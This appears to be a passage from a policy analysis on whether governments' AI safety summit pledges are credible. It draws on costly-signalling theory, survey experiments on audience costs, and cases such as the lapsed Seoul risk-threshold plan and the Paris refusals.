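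Inspectors make mistakes, so a restrained government will sometimes be penalized too, which the example has ignored so far. If inspectors wrongly find it in breach 5% of the time, it loses 1.5 on average from a penalty of 30, and it still signs. But if they also catch only 5% of real breaches, the penalty has to exceed 120 to separate the types. The restrained government would then lose more than 6 on average to false findings, so it would refuse to sign. With these numbers, a penalty can separate the types only if inspectors catch a cheat more than 1.5 times as often as they wrongly accuse a restrained government.

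Keeping the promise can be costly too. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that states making threats can often find signals that cost an honest sender nothing. When states instead try to reassure a rival that they will not exploit it, Yoder argues, the best-known signals, such as military cuts and arms control agreements, usually cost even an honest sender something. A state that disarms to reassure one rival becomes more exposed to others.

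A government that limits its AI work to reassure one rival could be exposed to a third country in the same way. At a penalty of 30, false findings add 1.5 to a restrained government's costs. It signs if the exposure costs it 2, for a total of 3.5, but refuses if the exposure costs 3, for a total of 4.5. A higher penalty would only make it more reluctant.

### Revealing a racing government, or making it keep its word

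The calculation assumed that a racing government would either cheat or refuse to sign, but such a government could also sign and keep its promise to avoid the penalty. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, points out that scholars had often confused commitment, which changes what a government will do, with signalling, which reveals what it already wanted to do. A penalty can do either, depending on how much a racing government would lose by holding back.

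Suppose q × P is 7 and, to keep the sum simple, that being believed is worth 6 to a racing government whether or not it then cheats. Its choices are:

| What holding back would cost it | Refuse to sign | Sign and cheat | Sign and keep its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 6 − 7 = −1 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 − 7 = −1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

A racing government that would lose 8 by holding back refuses to sign, so a rival can infer from a signature that the signer is restrained. A racing government that would lose only 5 will sign and keep its promise. The rival then can't tell whether a signer is a restrained government or a racing one bound by its promise, but it can expect restraint from either. If q × P were only 4, both racing governments would sign and cheat, each gaining 2.

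In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) find the same three outcomes in a model of a state defending something a challenger wants. A large enough penalty for backing down can discourage a weak defender from making the threat. It can also make a weak defender fight when it would otherwise have given way, which causes more wars. When the penalty is too small for either, weak defenders bluff, challengers sometimes test defenders' threats, and some of the defenders they test turn out to be serious.

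The difference between a cost that reveals a government's intentions and one that binds it matters most to a rival when the penalty might disappear, for example because a new government withdraws from the agreement or inspectors lose access to data centres. A restrained government would still hold back, but one that had held back only for fear of the penalty would start racing. A rival that had mistaken that fear for restraint would be unprepared.

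Sawada and colleagues also propose a less costly kind of signal. Before a state knows how strongly it will feel about a future dispute, it commits itself to a rule that sets which costly action it will take for each level of feeling. The state gives up only its freedom over what to signal, and can still choose to fight or back down. Because the rule fixes the meaning of each action, the action no longer has to be costly enough to deter imitators, and the state can use the least costly one that others can see.

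In some cases the usual meaning of a costly action is reversed. When a state is likely to be resolved, the best rule makes the unresolved state take the costly action, so doing nothing becomes the sign of resolve. The authors suggest using laws and automated systems to make such a rule binding, and cite the American DEFCON alert levels as an existing scheme that links threats to visible, costly steps.

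Governments could try something similar for AI. Parliament could pass a law requiring a public notice whenever ministers allow a company to release a model against the advice of government testers. The notice would cost almost nothing to publish, but as long as ministers obeyed the law, the absence of a notice would be good evidence of restraint. However, a government racing to develop AI would have every reason to repeal the law or stop asking the testers for advice.

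### Four kinds of cost

Sunk costs and tied hands differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two differences make four combinations, of which theorists had named only two. The other two are installment costs, which the sender will bear over time whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it bears at once and recovers by keeping its word.

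The AI examples in the table come from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University:

| | Paid whatever the sender does later | Depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs, such as large investments in facilities for testing AI | Reducible costs, such as investments in AI models whose workings people can interpret |
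| Paid later | Installment costs, such as continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centres | Tied-hands costs, such as public commitments to test and evaluate models |

Quek explains installment costs with the example of an American nuclear base abroad. Building it is a sunk cost, and guarding and running it for years afterwards is an installment cost. The running costs can easily be larger, so an observer who counted only the construction would underestimate the signal. The Pentagon put the total cost of building special nuclear storage at existing local airbases at $384 million, and Quek estimates that one base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year to maintain.

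A government can stop paying installments, though some are almost impossible to escape, for instance when closing a base would cost more than keeping it open. Where a government could simply stop, Quek notes that it may also need to tie its hands before anyone believes it will go on paying. This applies to a promise to keep monitoring AI chips for ten years, unless something would punish the government for stopping early.

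Reducible costs make a promise less costly to keep. Quek compares them to packing one's bags before threatening to move out. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. This did not improve the odds of winning a war, but it made one less costly. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, one of the last reports Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a settlement.

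Reducible costs may suit a promise of restraint even better than they suit a threat. In the appendix to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a state that can recover its whole cost by fighting still loses the money if its threat succeeds, because no war takes place. But a government that keeps a promise of restraint does so without anyone having to challenge it, so it should always recover what it paid. A bond that a government forfeits if it breaks its word has the same advantage.

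CSET's examples are useful, but some fit their categories loosely. Interpretable models are a reducible cost only if the developer loses the investment by breaking its word. A racing developer could recover the money without keeping any promise, by using the same research to find faults in its models and improve them. CSET also lists licensing requirements under sunk costs, although the fees and paperwork are ongoing and fall mostly on companies. Its general definition of a costly signal, one for which the sender incurs a cost if it backs down, excludes sunk costs, since the sender bears those either way.

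CSET's best example is Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET counts the income Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. This kind of cost can separate types of company, because one determined to be first would lose more by waiting than one that was not. But outsiders could not see Anthropic's reasons. A company might also wait because its product was not ready, and an observer would need to rule that out before treating the delay as a signal.

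### What Quek's participants believed

Quek tested all four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults, using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read that Country X had a territorial dispute with Country Z and had threatened war unless Z withdrew. Each read about only one kind of cost, which Quek set at random to 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. In the reducible version, for example, X had incurred a cost of 10 and would recover all 10 if it carried out its threat.

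Participants then judged how likely X was to carry out the threat, which gave a score from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average scores were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Gain from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

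A high cost made the threat more believable for sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs. The evidence for installment costs is weaker. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 0.35 about 15% of the time, though the gap between the low and high costs was narrowly significant (p = 0.040). Quek suggests that people discount future costs.

A low cost raised the score only when it was reducible, by 0.93. For the other three kinds of cost, the score fell slightly, by amounts that could easily be chance. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can suggest weakness, because a determined sender would have sent a bigger one. If the same is true of promises, governments that attach small costs to a summit pledge may gain no credibility.

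Nearly all of the extra gain in credibility from reducible costs comes from their lower starting point. At a cost of zero, all four versions describe the same threat, yet the average score ranged from 3.11 in the reducible version to 4.45 in the tied-hands version. That gap is larger than the gain in any version except the reducible one, and the wording alone probably caused it. At a cost of 10, reducible and tied-hands threats were almost equally credible, at 4.95 and 4.91. The steady rise in credibility as the reducible cost increased from 0 to 2 to 10 is better evidence that reducible costs work differently.

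Many participants also took costless threats seriously. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a costless threat found it credible. In Quek's earlier games, played for money, costless threats deterred 51% of online players and 56% of laboratory players. If the public reads summit declarations the same way, a costless signature may impress voters more than it impresses a rival's intelligence analysts.

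### From the laboratory to diplomacy

Quek's participants judged a threat of war between two unnamed countries, not a promise of restraint. They knew the exact cost of the signal and had nothing to lose if they guessed wrong. Quek chose this simple setting to keep each kind of cost separate. He also cites an earlier study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did. But diplomats have to estimate the cost themselves, usually from partial information about a government they already have opinions about.

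Real signals also mix several kinds of cost. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilizing an army both sinks costs, because the state has to pay for it whatever happens, and ties hands, because it improves the chances of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. In his model leaders can bluff, which they never do in Fearon's models of pure sunk-cost and pure tied-hands signals. An AI testing agreement could similarly combine a new laboratory, yearly running costs and embarrassment for anyone who withdrew, and an observer would have to work out how much each part would cost a government racing to develop AI.

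Robert Jervis raised an older puzzle in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 were cheap and did little to improve America's military position, so observers should have discounted them. Yet governments often send such signals. Quek argues that these moves contain costs that people overlook. Kennedy's plans for fallout shelters, for example, would have made a war less costly for Americans, which made the threat to fight for Berlin more believable. The explanation is plausible, but it is easier to find a hidden cost after a signal has worked than to predict which signals will work.

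Receivers may also misread signals that really are costly. In Quek's earlier games, players with strong reasons to fight were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts, but players who saw the signal were no more likely to give way. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, argue that people accept signals that fit what they already believe and dismiss those that don't.

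Suspicion has a larger effect when it also changes how an observer reads the signal. The suspicious observer in the earlier example began at 10% and moved to 36% after a signal that restrained governments send five times as often as racing ones. If suspicion also makes the observer treat that signal as only one and a half times as likely from a restrained government, they reach 14%.

Reassurance may be especially hard to convey. *Quick on the Draw* (2022), a survey experiment with Americans, found that respondents had a negative bias and readily took aggressive acts as proof of hostility. If a government is trying to show restraint on AI, one new military programme could outweigh several costly signals of that restraint.

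CSET adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and from companies in other countries. A delay that looks expensive to a regulator may look like ordinary caution to a rival firm. Some signals are also unintended. A government might cancel a project to save money, and a rival might read the decision as a promise. CSET recommends that officials practise with such signals in crisis exercises and discuss them with allies and competitors.

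*International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, a survey experiment from May 2024, tested promises of peace rather than threats. In it, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan was planning a massive military build-up, and some also read that this went against the country's earlier commitment to peace. All of them then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments. Mentioning the broken commitment lowered the average rating by 0.40 for China and by 0.16 for Japan. The share of people likely to believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 points for Japan, though the fall for Japan was not statistically significant.

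A loss of trust like this can act as a tied-hands cost, and for a rival such as China it is fairly large. But respondents were not significantly less willing to work with either government after learning of the broken commitment. A racing government might accept the loss of trust if other countries kept trading and negotiating with it as before. In the earlier calculation, its breach would be detected, but P would still be small.

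## Whether voters punish leaders for broken international promises

A government that is not deterred by other countries' distrust may still keep a promise if breaking it would reduce its support at home. Fearon (1994) set out the standard theory of this loss of support, known as audience costs, in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. He modelled an international crisis as a public contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which rise as the confrontation goes on. A leader who doesn't intend to fight therefore has reason to give way early, so each side can learn about the other's willingness to fight from how long the other holds out.

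Other researchers have since applied the theory to promises about trade, the climate and staying out of wars. Voters can hold a leader to such a promise only if five things happen:

- The leader makes the promise in public.
- The leader breaks it in a way that outsiders can see.
- Voters learn of the breach.
- Enough of them mind to reduce their support.
- The leader expects all this before deciding whether to break the promise.

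A rival government has to expect it too, or the promise will tell the rival nothing.

The leader's loss shrinks quickly if any of these is weak. Suppose a breach lowers a leader's approval by 12 points among voters who hear of it. If only one voter in ten hears, overall approval falls by 1.2 points, well within the margin of error of an ordinary opinion poll. The penalty P in the earlier calculation would then be small, however reliably inspectors detected the breach.

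### Broken threats and broken promises to hold back

Researchers have mostly tested whether voters disapprove of leaders who break international promises. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked Americans to judge a president's response when one country invaded another. In one version the president threatened to use force and then did nothing, and in the other the president stayed out from the start. Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. Asked why they disapproved, 72% of respondents cited the president saying one thing and doing another.

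A president can fail to act after pledging to, or act after promising not to. *Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, tested both cases in 2014 on 2,226 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk. The experiment used a similar invasion story and divided respondents into six groups. In two of the groups, the president explained the change of course by citing new information and the agreement of military experts.

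| What the president said and did | Approval | Compared with a president who did the same but kept their word |
|---|---|---|
| Said the US would stay out, and stayed out | 51% | |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 22 points lower |
| Threatened force, then stayed out, citing new information | 65% | 14 points higher |
| Threatened force, and used it | 53% | |
| Said the US would stay out, then used force | 41% | 12 points lower |
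| Said the US would stay out, then used force, citing new information | 51% | 2 points lower, which could be chance |

Respondents punished a president about half as much for breaking a promise to stay out as for failing to carry out a threat. Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons. The threat named the event that would trigger it, so respondents could easily see that the president had not followed through. The promise had no stated conditions, and people may have taken it to mean that the United States would stay out "at this time". Respondents were also 8 points more likely to assume that a president who broke a promise to stay out had learned something new.

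Even 12 points may overstate how much voters punish a broken promise. The comparison group read about a president who had warned the invader before using force, and some respondents may have approved of the warning. Later evidence is mixed. Quek (2017) found that Americans punished a leader for breaking a commitment to peace, but when Takei and Paolino (2023) repeated the test by Levy and colleagues, they found no penalty for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict.

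New information matters a great deal for AI because a leader would nearly always have some to cite. Suppose a president promises to block models that the government's testers judge dangerous and then lets one through. The president can say that a rival country has just released something more powerful and that security officials now advise against waiting. Judging by the table, that explanation could remove most of the penalty from voters. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested new intelligence and expert agreement separately and found that each reduced the penalty. The explanation would probably be less effective if the testers said publicly that the president was wrong, but the study's main experiment didn't include experts who disagreed.

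### Voters who already have an opinion

Voters also have views about the policy itself. Someone who wants faster AI development may be pleased when a leader breaks a promise to slow it down. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, objected that the earlier experiments on threats could not separate reactions to the policy from reactions to the broken commitment. A respondent who disliked military threats might rate the president lower for making one, whether or not the president followed through.

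To separate them, Chaudoin gave about 3,500 Americans a story about trade. In the story, a European company had begun to undercut an American maker of metal brackets, and the president had to decide whether to restrict imports. Everyone read that restrictions would save jobs at the American firm. One group also read that restrictions would violate trade agreements with Europe and that Europe would sue. Others read that restrictions would cost jobs in construction, read a vague statement that restrictions would have bad consequences, or read no opposing argument. Everyone then learned that the president had imposed the restrictions.

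Reading about the violated agreements lowered approval by 10.8 points compared with reading no opposing argument. Chaudoin also asked respondents what they thought of free trade:

| View of free trade | Approval, no opposing argument | Approval, agreements violated | Fall in points | How often chance alone would produce such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 57.6% | 52.4% | 5.2 | 31% of the time |
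| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | 14.0 | 6% |
| Against | 95.2% | 88.9% | 6.3 | 21% |
| All respondents | 68.8% | 58.0% | 10.8 | Under 1% |

Chaudoin (2014) concluded that only people without an opinion reacted to the broken promise, as he had in an earlier version of the paper. The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. Approval fell in all three groups, and falls of 5 or 6 points may be real but too small to show clearly in groups of this size. The reaction of people with no opinion is also hard to interpret, because the vague argument alone lowered their approval by 7.6 points. Mentioning the agreements lowered it by only about 6 points more, which could easily be chance. Some of these people may have been responding to criticism of any kind.

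A follow-up supports Chaudoin's main point better. Before some respondents read the story, he asked them questions that linked trade to job losses. Among those respondents, the violated agreements lowered approval by only 2.4 points, compared with about 10 among the rest. A leader who wanted to abandon a promise on AI could try something similar by first talking about the race with China.

Kenya joined the International Criminal Court in 2005, but this national commitment meant very different things to different voters. After violence following the 2007 election, the court pursued six politicians from both sides. In a January 2012 poll, 82% of people in the western region of Nyanza were happy about this, compared with 44% in the Central region, where some of the accused had strong support. Chaudoin thinks people were very likely judging the politicians rather than Kenya's promise to the court.

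He also tested why people object to a broken agreement, with about 500 respondents. Some read that the country would be going back on its word, some that Europe would retaliate, and some that the World Trade Organization's court would find the restrictions illegal. Each reason lowered approval by 10 to 12 points. The effects of retaliation and illegality were slightly larger and statistically clearer than the effect of going back on its word, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI summit statements don't provide for a court or for retaliation, so a leader who ignored one would face only the objection that the country had gone back on its word.

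Many voters probably have no firm opinion on a subject as technical as risk thresholds for AI models. If Chaudoin is right, a broken promise could sway these voters most, but they are also the least likely to be following the subject when a leader breaks one.

### Whether voters hear of a breach

In these experiments, the researcher tells everyone about the breach, but people can still miss it. At the end of his survey, which took about nine and a half minutes on average, Chaudoin asked people which opposing argument they had read. Only two-thirds of those who had read about the trade agreements picked the right answer from a list of four. Voters who come across a summit promise once in the news, and its breach a year later, will take in less.

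Public criticism from other governments can make voters more likely to punish a broken promise. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested this with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies on social pressure instead of sanctions when countries miss their targets. In 2018 they gave 2,884 Americans a story in which the United States had pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25%. Depending on the version, the government then passed no new laws, cut emissions by 5%, or cut them by the full 25%. Half the respondents also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed.

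Without criticism from other countries, 17% approved of doing nothing, 64% approved of the 5% cut and 73% approved of the full cut. With it, approval of the 5% cut fell to 42%, while the other two figures barely moved, presumably because people could see a partial cut as either a success or a failure. Keeping the whole promise instead of making the 5% cut therefore raised approval by 9 points without criticism and by about 30 with it.

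Governments can also respond to criticism. When the American government in the story apologised and promised to do more, criticism of the 5% cut lowered approval of its actions by 8 points instead of 22. Telling other countries to mind their own business did little to help. Tingley and Tomz stress that they measured how people would react if they heard the criticism, and many would not hear it. They also expect that ratings of particular politicians might have moved less than approval of the government's actions.

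Climate pledges have numerical targets, which AI summit statements lack. Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Do Pledges Bind?*, argue that voters will punish leaders for missing a climate target even without foreign criticism, because a target makes it easy to tell who is on track. They examined about 95,000 American television news segments from 2009 to 2020 and found that those mentioning the Paris Agreement used more language about countries being on or off track. In their experiments, candidates' positions on the American climate commitment were among the strongest predictors of how people would vote. Voters were also harsher on a president who missed the target when other countries were meeting theirs.

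One of these experiments was designed to separate the effect of keeping a promise from support for the policy itself. All participants read that a president's policies were generally good for the climate, and half also read that the policies were likely to help the country meet its pledge. That half approved of the president more. But they may have taken "likely to help meet the pledge" as a sign that the policies were stronger, so the result may still partly reflect support for the policy.

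Casler and colleagues add that voters may punish leaders less when a pledge is imprecise. They also studied climate change, an issue many voters already cared about. In a 2024 poll, 39% of registered American voters called it very important to their vote. A missed AI pledge would have a similar effect only if voters gave AI comparable weight and the pledge contained something as easy to check as a percentage.

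### Doubts from history, and what rivals expect

Historians and political scientists who study real crises have found little sign of the punishment that appears in surveys. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. They found no case in which a public that had opposed using force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs played a part, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat.

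They consider the Suez crisis of 1956 the clearest example of an ultimatum, and count it as a case where the democratic side backed down without punishment at home. They also reexamine the 1898 confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda, on the Nile, which seems to support the theory. The British government published its uncompromising letters to France, which made it hard to retreat. But the British public was already furious about French advances before the letters were published, and the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had been inclined to be more flexible.

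Snyder and Borghard give several reasons why audience costs are rare. Leaders avoid clear commitments and usually leave themselves a way out. The public judges a policy more by its results than by its consistency with earlier statements, and it cares about national honour whether or not the leader has made a threat. A leader who is about to leave office, or whose position is secure, may not care about punishment. Snyder and Borghard also doubt that surveys reflect real politics, because a survey draws attention to the broken commitment in a way that news coverage often doesn't.

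Defenders of the theory reply that historians rarely see leaders punished for breaking their word because leaders who expect heavy punishment make only the threats they mean to carry out. Kenneth Schultz made this argument in 2001. Snyder and Borghard accept that it needs answering but think it goes too far. Leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, and researchers can study what happens to those who do. The theory also needs some real risk of punishment, or leaders would have nothing to fear.

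The same argument applies to AI summits. Ministers who feared being caught breaking a promise would choose verbs like "support" and "strive", so few voters would see one broken. A lack of punishment after a summit would therefore not prove that voters are indifferent, nor would it make such vague promises more believable.

Another doubt is whether rivals understand the mechanism. Fearon's example was President Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which should have shown the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that Kennedy could not easily retreat. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in 2012 that Khrushchev did not seriously take American domestic politics into account. Snyder and Borghard expect such mistakes because people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is and to explain its behaviour by its character rather than the pressures on it.

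Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this in October 2025. They asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign country in a dispute with the United States over an American military base. The country's leader either threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, or made no threat and did nothing. Respondents then judged whether the leader's own people would approve.

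Respondents expected the leader's approval to be 28.6 points lower after the empty threat. The expected fall was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A threat also made respondents more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship. Takei and colleagues conclude that leaders of both kinds of state can tie their hands by making public threats. They also argue that studies of real crises tend to underestimate the effect, because an opponent who takes a leader's audience costs seriously may give way before a crisis starts.

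This answers part of Trachtenberg's doubt, since ordinary people in a threatened country do expect the leader who made the threat to be punished for backing down. It doesn't show that governments expect the same. Takei and colleagues cite research in which experienced leaders relied more on their existing beliefs than on an adversary's signals, but also a study in which members of the Israeli parliament judged an opponent's resolve much as the American public did. Because Takei and colleagues compared a threat with silence, some of the expected disapproval may be for making a reckless threat in the first place. A promise of restraint on AI is not reckless in that way, so people abroad may expect a smaller penalty for breaking one.

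The result for dictatorships is relevant to China, which signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. Chinese voters cannot remove their leaders, but Takei and colleagues cite work by Jessica Weeks suggesting that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs as high as those of democracies. In those autocracies, the audience is mainly the elite around the leader. An American official judging a Chinese promise on AI would therefore need to know whether senior party figures cared about it, which is much harder to learn than an approval rating.

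### The Seoul promise on risk thresholds

The Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds, which lapsed in February 2025, is the closest thing to a broken promise in the summit declarations, so it is a good case for seeing how the five conditions apply in practice.

The promise was public, but voters could have heard a firmer version than the one in the statement ministers signed. In the UK government's press release, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". A voter who had read only the press release could reasonably have felt let down, and would have had much more to complain about than one who had read the statement.

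The breach was also hard to see. Officials could have met the ambition by circulating draft proposals among themselves without anyone outside knowing, and the statement didn't specify who would write the proposals or who would report on them. The ministers in Seoul also looked forward to a new edition of the international scientific report on AI safety, due in time for the Paris summit. Anyone could check whether the report had come out, because it was a named document with a due date, and it was published in January 2025.

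To notice the missing thresholds, a voter would have had to compare two diplomatic texts published nine months apart. Opposition politicians, campaigners or journalists can make that comparison for voters, and foreign governments can make it loudly, as in the experiment by Tingley and Tomz. But the ministers of 27 countries and the EU had set the ambition together and all had missed it, so no government was in a good position to criticise another. In the experiments by Casler and colleagues, voters were harsher on a leader who missed a target when other countries met theirs, but no country met this one.

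Tingley and Tomz cite an argument by Carnegie and Carson that criticising a violation may weaken a rule by showing people how common the violation is. If a campaigner listed all 27 countries that had produced no thresholds, some voters might conclude that such promises matter little.

By the time of the Paris summit, voters could no longer punish three of the leaders whose governments had done most to produce the text, because those leaders were already out of power for reasons unrelated to AI. Rishi Sunak's government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, lost the British general election in July 2024. South Korea's parliament impeached and suspended President Yoon Suk Yeol, the other host, that December. Joe Biden left office in January 2025.

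British voters who wanted to blame the new Labour government would have had to blame it for a promise its opponents had made. They could do so, as the president in Chaudoin's survey scenario lost approval for violating agreements even though nothing suggested he had signed them himself. But respondents also read that Europe would sue, and a new government that drops its predecessor's "ambition" faces no such threat.

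### The American reversal

In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A foreign government that had taken the American signature at Bletchley as a sign of lasting caution would have been mistaken.

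However, revoking the order did not clearly break anything the United States had agreed to at Bletchley. The Declaration's only firm promises were to talk and study together, so an opponent who accused Trump of breaking it would have struggled to identify which promise he had broken.

Trump had also promised his own voters the opposite, since the 2024 Republican platform pledged to repeal Biden's order. If he had kept the order to keep American policy consistent abroad, he would have broken a much more explicit promise at home. Audience costs in this case gave him a reason to reverse the policy. Any foreign government that relies on American voters to enforce a summit statement has to consider whether those voters heard the summit promise or a conflicting domestic one.

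Party loyalty probably reduces the penalty further. In the climate experiment, foreign criticism of a 5% cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and by 15 among Republicans. A Republican president would therefore still lose approval, but less among the voters he depends on most. Casler and colleagues similarly found that some Republicans supported keeping climate commitments in principle, but that this made little difference to which candidate they chose.

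Some leaders who have made more recent promises on AI are also unlikely to face voters again. Emmanuel Macron convened the Paris Call of November 2026, and the French constitution bars him from a third consecutive term in 2027. Trump, whom the American constitution bars from being elected again, agreed with Xi Jinping that month that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI. The simplest form of the theory, in which a leader fears losing the next election, doesn't apply to Macron or Trump, though both may care about their party's prospects or their place in history.

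Voters may be more likely to hold leaders to the Paris Call than to the earlier statements, because a journalist can check whether the promised repository of evaluation results exists and what is in it. An empty repository would be harder for a leader to explain than an unfulfilled ambition. But the call has no timetable, so its signers could plausibly say for some time that the work was under way.

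### An experiment on a broken AI promise

None of the experiments described here involved AI, and their results vary so much by issue that they give only a rough idea of how voters would react to a broken promise about AI. A good experiment on AI would hold the policy constant and change only the promise. Every respondent would read that the government had allowed a company to release a model that official testers judged dangerous. One group would read nothing about an earlier promise. A second would read that the president had expressed an ambition, at an international summit, to develop limits for such models. A third would read that the president had promised at the summit to block any model that failed the tests. The researchers would then ask respondents whether they approved of the president and how they would vote.

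A fourth group would read a vague criticism of the decision, with no mention of a promise, to show how much of any fall in approval came from hearing criticism at all. Chaudoin's results suggest this could be a large part. The researchers should also ask about people's views on AI some weeks beforehand, so that the story can't influence the answers. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two groups takes roughly 1,600 people in each when about half approve, so the four groups would need about 6,300. Comparing people with and without firm views on AI would take more.

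Two further variations would be relevant to the summits. In one, the previous president would have made the promise. In the other, the president would say that a rival country had just released a more powerful model. If approval recovered as much as it did in the experiment by Levy and colleagues, a leader who abandoned restraint could avoid most of the loss of approval by pointing to the race, even though that is when a rival most needs the promise to hold.

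Such an experiment would still tell people about the breach, so it could not measure how many would hear of it on their own. To measure this, researchers could ask a separate sample which international meetings and agreements they had heard of, from a list that included the AI summits and one or two invented names. The invented names would show how many people claim to recognise things they don't. Multiplying the share who really knew of a promise by the fall in approval among people who learned it was broken would give a first estimate of how much approval a leader would lose by breaking it.

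Researchers would also need to ask people in a rival country how much punishment they expected the leader to face for breaking a promise, as Takei and colleagues did for threats. Officials who work on AI or arms control would be better respondents than the general public, though harder to recruit in large numbers. If those officials expected no punishment, a promise would do little to reassure them, even if voters at home were ready to punish the leader for breaking it.

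## What governments reveal by signing, refusing or keeping a text non-binding

Few voters will hear that a leader ignored a summit statement, so fear of punishment at home does little to make the statements believable. Observers can still learn something from who signs, because each government chooses for itself, but only if some governments would rather not sign.

In the earlier example, 10% of racing governments and 5% of restrained ones refused a text. A refusal lowered the observer's belief in a government's restraint from 40% to 25%, while a signature would have raised it only to about 41%. A refusal changes the belief more because it is rarer. Out of 100 governments, 92 sign and 8 refuse, and the observer's beliefs about all 100 must still average 40%. A rise of just over one point for each of the 92 signers therefore balances a fall of 15 points for each of the 8 refusers.

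A refusal to sign, however rare, helps distinguish racing governments from restrained ones only if one kind refuses more often than the other. An observer therefore needs to know why a government did not sign, and whether anyone asked it to.

### China's missing signature in Seoul

The list of ministers that opens the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) does not include China. But *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions that day.

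The hosts of the Seoul summit invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the American think tank CSIS. China therefore had no chance to refuse the leaders' Seoul Declaration, and its absence from the text is better evidence of the hosts' choices than of China's views.

Something similar happened at Bletchley. China signed the Declaration on the first day, but a news report carried by Virgin Radio Dubai said that it was absent on the second and did not join the agreement on testing models. China's science ministry replied that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the second day's meeting. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain had left China off its list of "like-minded" participants and declined to explain why. It is unclear from these accounts whether China turned down the testing agreement or never had the chance to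 join it.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the clearest case of China declining to sign a text, but the British press release that reported China's participation did not include a reason for the missing signature. Since Bletchley, ministers had added specific severe risks and a plan to look for thresholds. China later signed the Paris and New Delhi texts, which contain no thresholds, so it may prefer statements that do not constrain its own developers. It may equally have objected to joining on the second day of a summit whose leaders had already agreed on a declaration without it.

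China faced no visible penalty for staying out. The UK government described China as having "engaged" in the discussions and said it looked forward to further engagement.

### Two refusals in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign in Paris, for reasons that point in opposite directions.

The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that many people attributed the American refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. He also cites a Times report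 that the US had wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published text did refer to AI and energy and to a UN dialogue.

The American position had plainly changed. The previous administration had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the new one refused to sign the softer Paris statement, which dealt with catastrophic risk much less directly.

The American refusal is also unusually easy to believe, because by refusing in public the administration gave up the advantage of looking cautious. A promise of restraint would have been less credible. But many American companies and voters liked what Vance said, so the refusal is a weaker signal than one that hurt the administration with the people it cares about most.

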